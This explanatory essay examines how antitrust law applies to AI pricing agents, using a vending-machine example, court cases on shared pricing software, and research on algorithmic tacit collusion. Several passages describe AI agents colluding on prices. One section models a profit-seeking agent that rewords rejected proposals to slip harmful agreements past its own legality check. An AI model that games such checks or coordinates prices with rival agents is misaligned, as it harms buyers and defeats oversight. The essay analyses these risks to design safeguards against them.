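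The effects may also fall on people the agent isn't looking at. American Express had contracts that stopped merchants from steering customers toward cards with lower fees. *Market Definition and Anticompetitive Effects in Ohio v. American Express* explains that the question was whether the government could meet its burden with evidence that merchants paid elevated fees. The Court held that it could not, because a card company serves merchants and cardholders together, and higher merchant fees can pay for cardholder rewards. An agent that sets sellers' fees on an online marketplace would therefore need data about the buyers too.

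The second step requires evidence that the benefit is real and that the restraint produces it. The NCAA mostly failed this step because the trial court found no direct connection between its pay rules and what fans wanted to watch. The restraint must also benefit competition. In an earlier case discussed in *Alston*, defense lawyers had jointly refused court appointments until the government raised their pay, and the Court would not weigh the social good they claimed. Likewise, A's agent couldn't defend a price floor on soda by pointing out that its customers drink too much sugar.

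For the third step the agent needs a list of alternatives, which a language model can easily produce. A card loaded with money instead of bottles would also work in both machines, and it would let each operator charge its own price. That looks substantially less restrictive than the pass. But a skilled lawyer can think of a less restrictive version of almost any joint arrangement, so an agent that refused every plan with such an alternative would refuse nearly all cooperation. The Court doesn't require firms to choose the least restrictive arrangement. The trial judge ruled against the NCAA only after finding its rules "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary".

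### Is one site a market?

To show harm at the first step, a plaintiff usually has to define the market by identifying the sellers that buyers treat as alternatives. The two machines may be the whole market if they stand in a remote factory, but a small part of it if a shop across the street sells the same drinks.

A standard method is to imagine that one owner controls both machines and raises the price by 5%. If the owner would profit, the two machines form their own market, because customers have no good enough alternative. If the owner would lose money, the analyst adds the next closest seller, such as the shop, and repeats the test.

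The answer depends on how many sales the owner can lose before the price rise reduces profit. Let *s* be the price rise and *m* the profit margin, both as fractions of the original price. Each remaining sale earns *m* + *s* instead of *m*, so the owner breaks even when the share of sales lost is *s* / (*s* + *m*), which economists call the critical loss. At $1.80 a bottle and a cost of $1.50, the margin is 30 cents, or 16.7%. For a 5% price rise, the critical loss is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.167), or about 23%.

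The two machines together sell 100 bottles a day and make $30. After the increase, a bottle costs $1.89 and earns 39 cents, so the owner needs to sell 77 bottles to make as much as before. The site is a market if only 15 of the 100 buyers would leave, but not if 40 would walk to the shop.

A's agent can do this arithmetic instantly, but it rarely has a figure for the actual loss. It could raise A's price to $1.89 and count the lost sales, but most of those customers would just be buying from B instead. It could find out how many would leave the site altogether only if both machines raised their prices together, which is the price agreement whose harm it is trying to assess.

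The agent might learn something on days when B's machine is out of order, since A is then the only seller. It would need enough of those days to average out the weather and other chance events. It would also have to start from the competitive price. If A and B have already pushed the price up to $2.10, raising it another 5% may drive many customers to the shop. The agent would then wrongly conclude that the site is part of a larger competitive market, when the customers left because the price was already too high. Economists call this mistake the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case about packaging materials.

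### The cost of rules and the cost of mistakes

Throughout the law, lawmakers choose between flat bans, or rules, and case-by-case judgment, or standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts and courts give a standard its content afterward. The ban on price fixing is a rule in this sense, and the ban on unreasonable restraints is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write but less to apply, both for people deciding what to do and for the judges who review them, so they are the better choice for conduct that comes up often.

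The case for rules is stronger for commercial agents because one rule can apply to many more decisions. Suppose a developer spends $1 million studying one kind of agreement between vending operators and writing a rule for it. If the rule covers 100 proposals, it costs $10,000 per proposal. If the same agent runs 10,000 sites and each site receives 100 proposals, the rule costs $1 per proposal.

Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be, so a rule can be long. A sales manager won't remember fifty exceptions to a ban on talking to rivals, but an agent can check them all before it sends an email. The benefit of added detail is limited, because an agent can also exploit each exception. Stephen Breyer, in a passage quoted in *Alston*, warns that rules meant to capture every economic complexity may undercut their own purpose.

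Language models also make standards cheaper to apply. An agent can write a competent rule-of-reason memo in a minute, while a law firm might charge thousands of dollars for one. But the vending example is hard mostly because facts are missing, and writing the memo faster doesn't supply them.

Antitrust law has been moving toward standards. Crane (2007), in *Rules Versus Standards in Antitrust Adjudication*, describes a "creeping transition" from fixed categories to flexible, after-the-fact review of many factors. Developers of AI agents have less reason to make this shift, because an agent lacks a court's means of gathering evidence.

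Mistakes matter as much as the cost of deciding. Suppose a developer collects 100 typical proposals of one kind that competitors make to each other. Ninety would each cost buyers $1,000, and the other ten would each be worth $2,000 to buyers. A flat ban blocks all 100, which prevents $90,000 in harm but also loses $20,000 in benefits.

If the agent instead judges each proposal and gets a fraction *e* of them wrong, it approves some harmful proposals, at a cost of $90,000 × *e*, and rejects some good ones, at a cost of $20,000 × *e*. The total is $110,000 × *e*, so the ban costs less once the error rate exceeds about 18%. If each inquiry also costs $50, the threshold falls to about 14%.

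The mix of proposals matters even more than the agent's skill. With 50 harmful proposals and 50 good ones, the ban would lose $100,000 and judgment would lose $150,000 × *e*. The ban would then be better only if the agent were wrong more than two-thirds of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. This is a good reason for courts to ban a practice outright only when they expect nearly every instance of it to fail under the rule of reason, as their own rule requires.

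### When the judge profits from its own errors

Unlike a judge, an agent told to maximize profit often gains from approving a harmful agreement, because many agreements that hurt buyers raise the deployer's income. If the agent decides whether its own proposals are lawful, it will tend to err toward approving the profitable ones.

The table uses the same 90 harmful proposals and 10 good ones. In the last row, the agent rewords a rejected proposal and tries again, up to five times, with a separate 10% chance of error each time.

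| How the agent decides | Harmful proposals approved | Good proposals blocked | Loss to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | 0 | 10 | $20,000 |
| Judgment, wrong 10% of the time | 9 | 1 | $11,000 |
| Judgment, wrong 20% of the time | 18 | 2 | $22,000 |
| Approves every good proposal and a quarter of the harmful ones | 22.5 | 0 | $22,500 |
| Wrong 10% of the time, with five tries | about 37 | almost 0 | about $36,900 |

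An agent that is right 90% of the time does better than the ban if it gets one try, but much worse if it gets five. A developer who measured only the agent's accuracy on single proposals would miss this.

The number of harmful proposals may also grow once agents find that some get through. If it rose from 90 to 900, buyers would lose no more under a flat ban, because the agent would reject them all. Under case-by-case judgment with a 10% error rate, the loss would rise from $11,000 to $92,000.

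The developer could have a second model, trained without any reward for profit, decide on each proposal instead of the agent that benefits from it. The second model would see the facts of the proposal but not the agent's arguments for it. The developer could also treat a reworded proposal as the same proposal. Both steps should make the remaining errors more evenly split between wrongly allowing and wrongly blocking proposals, though neither supplies the missing data about customers.

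### Buying together and selling to a rival

A flat ban can prohibit useful conduct, such as joint purchasing. Suppose a supplier charges $1.50 a bottle but drops the price to $1.40 for orders of at least 100 bottles a day. A and B each sell 50 bottles a day. If they order together, each saves $5 a day, and customers may get part of the saving.

An agent that applied *Socony* literally would refuse. The opinion covers prices that competitors agree to pay as well as those they agree to charge, and the oil companies' offense was a joint buying program. But those companies bought gasoline to keep up the price they charged for it. A and B want a cheaper input, and each would still set its own retail price. Courts generally judge such buying groups under the rule of reason.

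A buying group has dangerous power over suppliers that can't sell to anyone else. The NCAA's members had that power as buyers of athletes' labor, and nobody in *Alston* disputed that their rules had lowered what athletes received. Two vending operators don't have that power over a drinks wholesaler, but they might have it over a local farm that makes juice only for their machines.

Through joint orders, each agent would also learn what the other pays and roughly how much it sells, which would make it easier to coordinate retail prices later. The developer could tell each agent to send its quantity directly to the supplier and to stay free to buy elsewhere. With those limits, joint purchasing by small buyers looks safe enough to permit.

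Selling wholesale to a rival raises a similar problem. If A buys bottles for $1.40 and resells some to its competitor B for $1.45, the two have to agree on the $1.45. An agent told never to agree on a price with a competitor would turn down this harmless sale. The ban needs an exception for the price of goods that one competitor actually sells to the other, but not for the price the buyer charges its own customers.

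Two agents could still use this exception to raise retail prices without mentioning them. Suppose A and B buy all their bottles from each other at $1.80 a bottle. If they trade equal numbers, the payments cancel out. But each operator now pays $1.80 for every bottle it sells, so it would have no retail margin if it kept its retail price at $1.80. Each also earns 30 cents whenever the other makes a sale, which gives it less reason to take the other's customers.

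The flaw in this arrangement is easy to find because both operators could have bought the same bottles elsewhere for $1.50. An agent should ask why a rival would accept a worse price than the market offers. If the only reason is that the deal changes how the two compete, the agent should decline it.

### Quick looks, safe harbors and human review

Courts have some options between a flat ban and a full inquiry. In a quick look, a judge can condemn an agreement that obviously threatens competition without a detailed study of the market. In *Alston*, the Court said that a quick look can also be enough to approve an agreement that obviously can't do harm. Its example was a joint venture of moving companies with 5.1% to 6% of the market. If the venture had cut its output, other movers would have taken the business and prices would have stayed the same.

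*Disapproval of Quick-Look Approval* (2022) objects to this second use. Courts created the quick look to make obviously harmful agreements easier to condemn, and the article argues that *Alston* turned it into a way for defendants to escape liability and even trial. The objection is stronger for profit-seeking agents because they may earn more by applying a list of approved acts too broadly, whereas applying a list of forbidden acts too broadly loses them some business. The approved list should therefore name specific acts, such as reporting a broken power outlet or arranging delivery times, rather than a general category like "harmless cooperation" that the agent would have to interpret.

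Market-share safe harbors are another compromise. In April 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued joint guidelines on how competitors may work together. According to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, these included "safety zones" for enforcement. The main one covered collaborations with no more than 20% of each affected market, but never agreements that were illegal per se. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in 2024 and opened an inquiry into possible new guidance in February 2026. They were still working on an update in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) cited algorithmic pricing as one reason collaboration had become more complicated.

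A developer could adopt the old 20% limit anyway, but the agent would still have to determine which market the 20% applies to. A and B have all of the vending sales at their site but a tiny fraction of the drinks sold in their city. The developer could define the market narrowly in advance, so that mistakes lead the agent to ask for help more often than necessary. The developer should also decide whose share counts. Thirty deployers with 2% each would all fall inside the safe harbor, even if the same agent ran all their businesses and made the same agreement for each.

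The agent can ask a person about proposals that are on neither list and outside any safe harbor. Suppose it correctly rejects 70 of the harmful proposals in the earlier example, correctly approves five good ones, and refers the other 25 (20 harmful and five good) to a reviewer. If each review costs $100 and the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the reviews cost $2,500 and the mistakes cost buyers $3,000. The total of $5,500 is well below the $20,000 lost under a flat ban.

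That result depends on the agent knowing which cases are doubtful, and on having enough reviewers. If ten thousand agents each refer one question a week and each question takes ten minutes, the deployer needs about 42 people working full time. Tired reviewers may start approving whatever they see. Reviewers also work for the deployer, who keeps the profits from a harmful agreement, so sending the question to a person doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The deployer can reduce it by using reviewers whose pay doesn't depend on sales and by recording each decision so that an outside auditor can check it.

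## What counts as an agreement: the court cases on shared pricing software

A rule that forbids a commercial agent to agree on prices with a competitor has to define what counts as agreeing. Rivals rarely sign a contract to fix prices, so courts infer agreements from weaker evidence, including letters that nobody answered. Since 2015 they have also had to decide whether firms are agreeing on prices when software sets them. That is easy when people make the deal and the software only carries it out, but harder when competing hotels or landlords each buy the same vendor's program and their prices rise.

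### Agreement and parallel conduct

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers unspoken agreements. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel pricing software, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit repeated the usual definitions of an agreement, including a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme".

Rivals can form an agreement under antitrust law without talking to each other. In the 1930s, a manager at Interstate Circuit, a Texas movie theater chain, sent the same letter to eight film distributors, with all eight listed as recipients. He asked each distributor to require cheaper theaters to charge at least 25 cents for its best films and to stop showing those films in double features. The distributors largely went along. Prosecutors had no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the letter with each other, but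 in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) the Supreme Court still found an agreement, because the distributors knew they were being invited to act together and took part. Each knew that the others had the same proposal, and each risked losing business if it imposed the terms alone.

Suppose a drinks supplier sends one email to vending operators A and B, suggesting that both charge $2.10 from Monday. Neither replies, but on Monday both charge $2.10. A court could infer an agreement from this, so an agent does not avoid liability just by not replying.

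Similar behavior, which lawyers call parallel conduct, isn't enough by itself to prove an agreement. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a new theater in a Baltimore suburb asked the major distributors for first-run films, and each one refused. Each had a business reason to refuse, since downtown theaters drew bigger audiences. A jury found no conspiracy, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. If A's agent sees B charging $1.90 and raises A's price to match, that is parallel conduct too.

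In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement before they can demand the defendants' internal files. This makes software cases difficult, because plaintiffs such as hotel guests can't see how a pricing program works.

Plaintiffs without direct evidence therefore rely on "plus factors", which are facts that make an agreement more likely than parallel conduct alone would. The Third Circuit lists three main kinds: a motive to fix prices, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. The first two prove little in a market with only a few sellers, because those sellers can see each other's prices and may avoid undercutting one another without an agreement.

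Courts need plus factors because they observe the firms from outside. An agent has access to the messages it has received and its reasons for changing its price, so it can apply the definition of agreement directly.

### Concerted practices and a message in Lithuania

Article 101 of the EU treaty covers concerted practices as well as agreements. A concerted practice exists when firms knowingly cooperate to avoid the risks of competing, even if they never reach an agreement. A firm may watch its competitors and adapt to what they do, but it may not have contact with them that reveals its plans. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough to establish a concerted practice.

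The same court applied this idea to software in *Eturas* (2016). Eturas ran an online booking system for Lithuanian travel agencies. In 2009 its administrator sent the agencies a message through the system announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, which the software then applied. An agency could still give a bigger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps.

The court held that sending the message didn't prove that an agency had read it. But if an agency knew about the message and did nothing, a national court could presume that it had joined a concerted practice. The agency could rebut the presumption by clearly objecting to the administrator, reporting the message to the authorities or regularly giving discounts above the cap.

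A human travel agent could plausibly claim that she never opened the message, but a commercial AI agent that processes its whole inbox would have trouble doing so, because its logs would record when it read the message and what it did next. In Europe, an AI agent that receives a proposal from a rival or a platform therefore has to object.

### Posters on Amazon

The first algorithm cases involved ordinary cartels that used software. David Topkins sold posters on Amazon's marketplace in the United States. In 2013 he and other sellers agreed on the prices of certain posters, and he wrote code that made pricing software apply the agreed prices. He pleaded guilty in 2015 and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine.

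Two British sellers of posters and frames, Trod and GB eye, agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site and configured their repricing software to carry out the agreement. GB eye reported the cartel to the UK's competition authority and escaped a fine, while Trod was fined £163,371 in 2016.

The software made these cartels easier to run. A human cartel member has to check competitors' prices and may be tempted to cheat, whereas a repricing program adjusts to a rival's price within minutes. But the legal question was no harder than it would have been with a paper price list, because people had agreed first. An agent that emails a competitor, accepts a price floor and then adjusts its prices to match has both made the agreement and carried it out by itself.

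### A wheel without a rim

In the harder cases, the competitors are connected through a vendor. Courts use the term "hub-and-spoke conspiracy" for an agreement among rivals that runs through a common supplier, customer or software vendor. The vendor is the hub, its clients are the spokes, and the clients' agreement with each other is the rim. Without a rim, there are only separate contracts between the vendor and each client.

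RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends apartment rents. Fortune (2025) reports that landlords get daily recommendations they don't have to follow, but critics object that the software has access to vast amounts of confidential data from competing landlords. Dozens of tenants sued after a 2022 ProPublica investigation. According to prosecutors, one landlord told RealPage that it had started raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. RealPage's lawyer has said that the company's use of data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

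Judges who let such cases proceed have disagreed on which test to apply. In December 2023, a federal judge in Tennessee let tenants' claims against RealPage and many landlords proceed, but applied the rule of reason because he didn't see the arrangement as the simple price fixing that courts ban outright. A year later, a federal judge in Seattle applied the per se rule in *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, a similar case about a competing program. In his view, the tenants had alleged a price-fixing agreement among landlords, and the use of an algorithm didn't change that.

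Other judges dismissed claims about pricing software before reaching that choice, as Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) notes. Two of the dismissed cases concerned casino hotels that used software from Cendyn. Both went to federal appeals courts, and the plaintiffs lost one appeal and won the other.

### Las Vegas and Atlantic City

Cendyn's software recommends room rates to hotels. Guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip originally claimed in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (9th Cir. 2025) that the hotels had agreed with each other to license the software and follow its recommendations. They also claimed that the separate licenses between Cendyn and each hotel had together raised prices. The guests abandoned the first claim during the appeal, so the Ninth Circuit decided only the second.

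The court upheld the dismissal. A license requires a hotel to pay for software, but it doesn't limit what the hotel may charge for a room or stop it from competing. The court compared Cendyn to a market research firm that several hotels hire to study their guests. They all learn the same things, but each still wants to take customers from the others. Even if every hotel knew that its competitors used Cendyn, choosing Cendyn too would be parallel conduct.

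On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal of *Cornish-Adebiyi*, allowing Atlantic City hotel guests to pursue their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other. The guests alleged that the hotels continuously sent Cendyn their private data on prices and occupancy, that its algorithm processed the data together, and that each hotel knew it did so. Cendyn had also allegedly led industry discussions on avoiding price wars, and one of its former executives had publicly advised hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

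| | Las Vegas (Ninth Circuit) | Atlantic City (Third Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licenses with Cendyn raised prices | The hotels agreed with each other to fix prices through Cendyn |
| Confidential data | No allegation that Cendyn used one hotel's data to price another's rooms | Cendyn allegedly processed the hotels' data together |
| Recommendations accepted | 90%, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90%, according to the guests |
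| Freedom to refuse | Hotels could override a price, but only staff with permission could do so | The same, and Cendyn allegedly scored hotels on how often they did |
| Result | Case dismissed | Case continues |

The Atlantic City hotels argued that they couldn't have fixed prices because each one kept the final say over its prices. The Third Circuit replied that firms fix prices when they agree on them, even if they don't always stick to the agreement. It treated the 90% acceptance rate as evidence that the hotels had agreed, but said a claim might fail if they had routinely departed from the software's recommendations.

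The court also gave weight to casino hotels' strong reason to fill empty rooms by cutting rates, since guests gamble. The plaintiffs alleged that in 2022 the hotels together rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The court wrote that it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for hotels keeping rates high in these conditions.

That goes too far. The hotels may have found they had been discounting rooms too heavily. The New Jersey regulator's reports, which the court cites, show that casinos' share of the industry's revenue fell from about 72% in 2017 to about 55% in 2019, while the share from rooms rose from 11% to 19%. Those figures could reflect the alleged conspiracy, but they could also mean that hotels were relying more on rooms and less on gamblers. The Ninth Circuit considered a similar change in Las Vegas and saw nothing anticompetitive in a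 hotel deciding to maximize profit instead of occupancy.

### Do the two rulings conflict?

Law firms disagree about whether the Third Circuit's decision conflicts with the Ninth's. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the Third Circuit as breaking from the Ninth. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) calls the conflict only potential. Paul, Weiss's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino-Hotels* notes that the Ninth Circuit never addressed the hub-and-spoke claim.

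The opinions are compatible. The Ninth Circuit says that hotels would "undoubtedly violate Section 1" if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's recommendations. It adds in a footnote that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others. The Atlantic City guests alleged both such an agreement and such sharing. The Third Circuit agrees that using the same software isn't illegal in itself. A research group had asked whether gas stations that use the same spreadsheet formulas would be breaking the law, and the court answered that the hotels had allegedly done much more. It cites *Gibson* only as part of the case's history and never criticizes it.

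The Third Circuit disagreed with Karen Williams, the trial judge in New Jersey. She had found the Atlantic City complaint much like the one from Las Vegas, and dismissed it partly because it didn't adequately show how Cendyn used the hotels' data. According to Holland & Knight (2026), she saw no allegation that Cendyn pooled the data, while the Third Circuit read the same complaint as alleging that it did. The appeals court also thought it unfair to expect guests to explain how secret software works before they could examine it.

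The Atlantic City guests still have to prove their claims, and the Third Circuit did not decide how the software works. If Cendyn does not combine the hotels' data, the guests will lose their best evidence that the hotels agreed with one another. In a California case, Yardi won after the court examined how its program worked and found that it didn't use one client's confidential data to set prices for another.

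The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *Gibson* in December 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Global Cartel Law Quarterly* (2026), and the Supreme Court declined to review it in April 2026. Neither appeals court decided which of the two tests applies. The Ninth Circuit found no restraint to evaluate under the rule of reason. The Third Circuit treated the claim as price fixing among competitors, which it calls a standard example of a per se offense, but decided only that the guests had alleged an agreement.

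### The RealPage settlement

The most detailed rules for pricing software come from the federal government's settlement with RealPage, which a federal judge in North Carolina approved in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets different rules for the data RealPage's software uses to set rents and the data used to train its models. The software generally can't use confidential data from properties with other owners when it sets a rent. RealPage may train models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. The models also can't identify geographic effects below the state level, which keeps them from learning how landlords in one city behave.

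To see why current data matters more, suppose A and B use the same pricing program, and the program has data showing that B's machine will run out of water by 3 p.m. It can tell A to charge $2.50 from then on. Without that information, A might stay at $1.80 for fear of losing customers to B. From B's sales last year, A could learn something about how much people drink in July, but little about B's stock this afternoon.

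Other terms keep the landlord in charge of the price. RealPage can't reward landlords for accepting a recommendation or make it harder to reject one. A landlord who wants the software to accept prices automatically must set the limits personally. Any daily limit on changes to a recommended rent must be the same for increases and decreases. RealPage also can't discuss pricing strategies in meetings with its clients.

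The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four. It binds RealPage but no other vendor. The government has also pursued landlords. In March 2026, the court entered a judgment against Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) from September explains a proposed judgment against another landlord, Pinnacle.

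Critics think the settlement is too weak because it lets RealPage keep using public data. "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project told Common Dreams. He is right if the landlords have agreed to follow the result, because competitors who agree on a pricing formula are fixing prices, whatever data the formula uses. If they haven't agreed, a ban on using public data would stop a landlord from checking what the building next door charges.

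### New laws in California and New York

Two states have added their own rules. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing someone into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. Plaintiffs under California's antitrust act also no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, so they can survive a motion to dismiss more easily than in federal court.

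New York's law took effect on December 15, 2025, and covers only residential rents. It targets software that gathers rent figures or other lease information from two or more owners, analyzes it and recommends what to charge. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents using these recommendations can violate the law without speaking to another landlord. The law doesn't exempt public data, and RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that restricting the use of such data violates its freedom of speech.

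An agent could follow New York's rule by checking what its pricing tool does, but under California's it would usually still have to work out whether there was a conspiracy. Neither definition depends on the technology, so a language model that reads B's posted price and suggests a price for A could be a common pricing algorithm in California if other firms use it too. That would not be illegal without a conspiracy or coercion.

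### Three instructions

These cases yield three instructions that an agent can follow before it sets a price.

1. Don't use a rival's confidential data. A's agent may read the price on B's machine, as any customer can. It may not get B's costs, stock or planned prices from B, from their common supplier or through a software vendor. Before it buys a pricing tool, it should ask whether other clients' private data affects the recommendations, and look elsewhere if the vendor won't say.

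2. Don't exchange price intentions with a rival. The agent tells customers its price by posting it. It doesn't tell B what it will charge next week or ask what B will charge, and it doesn't send the same information through a supplier or a platform.

3. Refuse and leave when invited. The agent tells the sender in writing that it will not take part, alerts its deployer and goes on setting its own price. Ignoring the message isn't enough, as *Eturas* shows.

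The third instruction should still let the agent charge a price that a rival has proposed if it would have charged that price without the message. Suppose B proposes $2.10 and A's agent refuses. The next day, A's supplier raises its price from $1.50 to $1.80 a bottle, and A wants to charge $2.10 to keep its margin of 30 cents. If the agent could never charge a price that a rival had proposed, B could block every increase by proposing every price from $1.81 to $3.00. The agent should keep the refusal and the supplier's invoice to show why it charged $2.10.

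None of the cases involved software that wrote the invitation itself. If A's and B's agents agree on a price by email, their owners may know nothing about it, so it isn't clear that the owners have had a meeting of minds. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp thinks that an operator has a duty to prevent foreseeable collusion between AI agents and can be sued for failing to do so. He hasn't decided whether the per se rule or the rule of reason should apply. After the cartels in Andon Labs' games, a deployer would find it hard to argue that collusion was unforeseeable.

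### Two agents on one model

Suppose A and B use separate commercial agents that run on the same language model. A and B have never spoken, and each agent has its own memory and instructions. Under *Gibson*, choosing the same supplier isn't an agreement, even if A knows what B uses. The Third Circuit would probably see the model as closer to the gas stations' spreadsheet than to Cendyn's alleged pool of data.

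That could change if information passes through the model. If its developer trains it on records of the agents' work, A's agent might learn what B pays for a bottle. A developer could adopt RealPage's terms and train only on business records that are at least a year old, with location details removed. It would also have to keep the two agents' memories separate while they work. A vendor that let one system see both sets of accounts and set both prices would be acting like Bob, the Third Circuit's hypothetical man who collects confidential pricing plans from everyone in a market and tells them all what to charge.

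The vendor's instructions matter as well. If the vendor gives both agents the same prompt, telling them to keep a 40% margin and never start a price war, the agents follow one pricing policy even though no confidential data has changed hands. The RealPage settlement restricts something similar. RealPage can't use the same supply or demand curve for competing properties in one metropolitan area, even if it built the curve without any private or transaction data. RealPage accepted this term in a settlement, so it doesn't make a shared prompt illegal for other companies, but a vendor could sensibly adopt the same rule.

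The vendor's sales pitch could supply the missing rim, the agreement between A and B. If the vendor tells both that its agents never undercut each other, and both sign up for that reason, their position starts to resemble that of the film distributors who received the same letter. Each knows what the other has been offered, and the offer is worth more if both accept. An agent choosing software for its deployer should treat such a pitch as an invitation to collude and refuse it.

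The hotels in *Gibson* could reject Cendyn's prices, and the Ninth Circuit expressly didn't decide whether a firm restrains trade by independently giving a third party binding power over its prices. A deployer who lets a vendor's agent set prices without review may be doing that. If the vendor can also change how all its agents set prices, one company effectively controls prices that competitors used to set separately.

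The three instructions do not cover one case. A's agent might reason that B's agent runs on the same model, will reason the same way and so will also choose $2.10. A's agent has used no confidential data, sent no message and received no invitation. Its owner has made no commitment to B, so a court would struggle to find an agreement, even with the agent's reasoning trace in evidence.

A developer can still forbid this reasoning by telling the agent not to count on a rival's similarity to itself when it sets a price. To check whether agent A obeys, the developer could run the same market twice, telling A in one run that B uses the same model and in the other that B uses a different one. If everything else is equal and A's price is consistently higher when it is told that B uses the same model, A is relying on the shared model to keep prices up.

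## High prices without any agreement

Two vending agents could keep their prices high without sending a message, sharing software or guessing that they run on the same model. Each only has to see the other's price and expect the other to respond to a price cut. This is tacit collusion, and American law allows it, even though customers may pay as much as they would pay a cartel. Case law therefore gives developers no rule against it, so a developer who wants an agent to avoid it first has to work out exactly what the agent should not do.

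### Why neither operator cuts its price

Suppose the competitive price at A and B's site is $1.80, meaning that neither operator can earn more by changing its price while the other charges $1.80. Each sells 50 bottles a day and makes $15. Then A raises its price to $2.50, and B matches it instead of taking A's customers. Together they now sell only 60 bottles a day, but they earn $1 on each, so each operator makes $30.

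A could drop its price to $2.49 and sell all 60 bottles, making about $60 that day. But if B went back to $1.80 the next day and stayed there, A would have to do the same. A would make $60 once and $15 a day after that, instead of $30 every day.

Whether that pays depends on how much A values later profit. Let *d* be the weight A gives to a dollar earned tomorrow, compared with a dollar earned today. A dollar earned in two days then counts as *d*², and so on. Keeping the price at $2.50 is worth 30 / (1 − *d*) to A, and undercutting is worth 60 + 15*d* / (1 − *d*). Multiplying both by 1 − *d* shows that keeping the price is at least as good when

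30 ≥ 60(1 − *d*) + 15*d*

which means that *d* must be at least 2/3. B faces the same choice, so the price can hold if both operators give tomorrow at least that weight.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the general condition for holding the high price. The weight on tomorrow's profit must be at least (*U* − *H*) / (*U* − *C*), where *U* is the profit from undercutting for one day, *H* the daily profit at the high price and *C* the daily profit at the competitive price. In this example the minimum is 30/45, or about 0.67. Almost any business meets the condition, because a dollar tomorrow is worth nearly as much as a dollar today. An agent told to maximize today's profit would undercut. An agent told to maximize long-run profit would hold the high price if it expected B to retaliate, so the more prudent-sounding instruction can be worse for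 customers.

The condition is harder to meet if B might not notice the cut. If B has an even chance of noticing, *d* must be at least 0.8. The condition is also harder to meet with more sellers. If five operators shared the 60 bottles, each would make $12 a day at $2.50 and $6 at the competitive price, while an undercutter could still make $60. *d* would then have to be at least 48/54, or about 0.89.

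Harrington defines collusion by this threat, not by the price. Under his definition, firms collude when their strategies reward a firm for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting. Prices can also be high for other reasons, such as a price floor that firms persuaded the government to set. If A and B charge $2.50 because each expects the other to retaliate against a cut, a developer would break the arrangement by building an agent that never retaliates. Removing the threat would change nothing if they charge $2.50 because neither has tried a lower price.

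### Measuring the increase

Researchers often measure such results with a profit-gain index:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Suppose a single owner of both machines would also choose $2.50. The index is then 0 at $1.80 and 1 at $2.50. At $2.10, where each operator makes $24, the index is 9/15, or 0.6.

The index can be misleading when prices are higher than a monopolist would charge. If both machines charged $3.50 and the site sold 15 bottles a day, each operator would make $15. The index would be 0, the same as under competition, even though customers would be paying a dollar more than a cartel would charge.

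### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs could learn to keep prices high. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimated long-run profits for each price it could charge, given the prices both firms charged in the last round. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries a random one, and updates the table with the profit it earns. The programs started with no information about the market and couldn't communicate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they settled at prices somewhat below the monopoly level, with a profit-gain index of about 0.85.

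Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut for a single round. The other cut its price too, and both prices gradually returned to the old level. The researchers took this as evidence of punishment. They had good reason to look for it. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, programs with no memory of past prices had restricted output even more than programs with a memory. A program without a memory can't punish a rival for past behavior, so those programs had probably failed to find their best strategy.

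The same doubt now applies to the 2020 result. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and saw the same reaction. Undercutting for one round lost money in 92% of pairs. But the programs also cut their prices when the researchers forced a rival to raise its price, which a cartel would have no reason to punish. A program that planned its cuts, knowing how its partner would react, could have increased its profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained until their behavior was stable, as in the original experiment, the gain was still 10.4%.

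So the reaction deterred a simple price cut but not a better-planned one. Prices stayed high because the programs had stopped experimenting by the end of training and never found the better plan.

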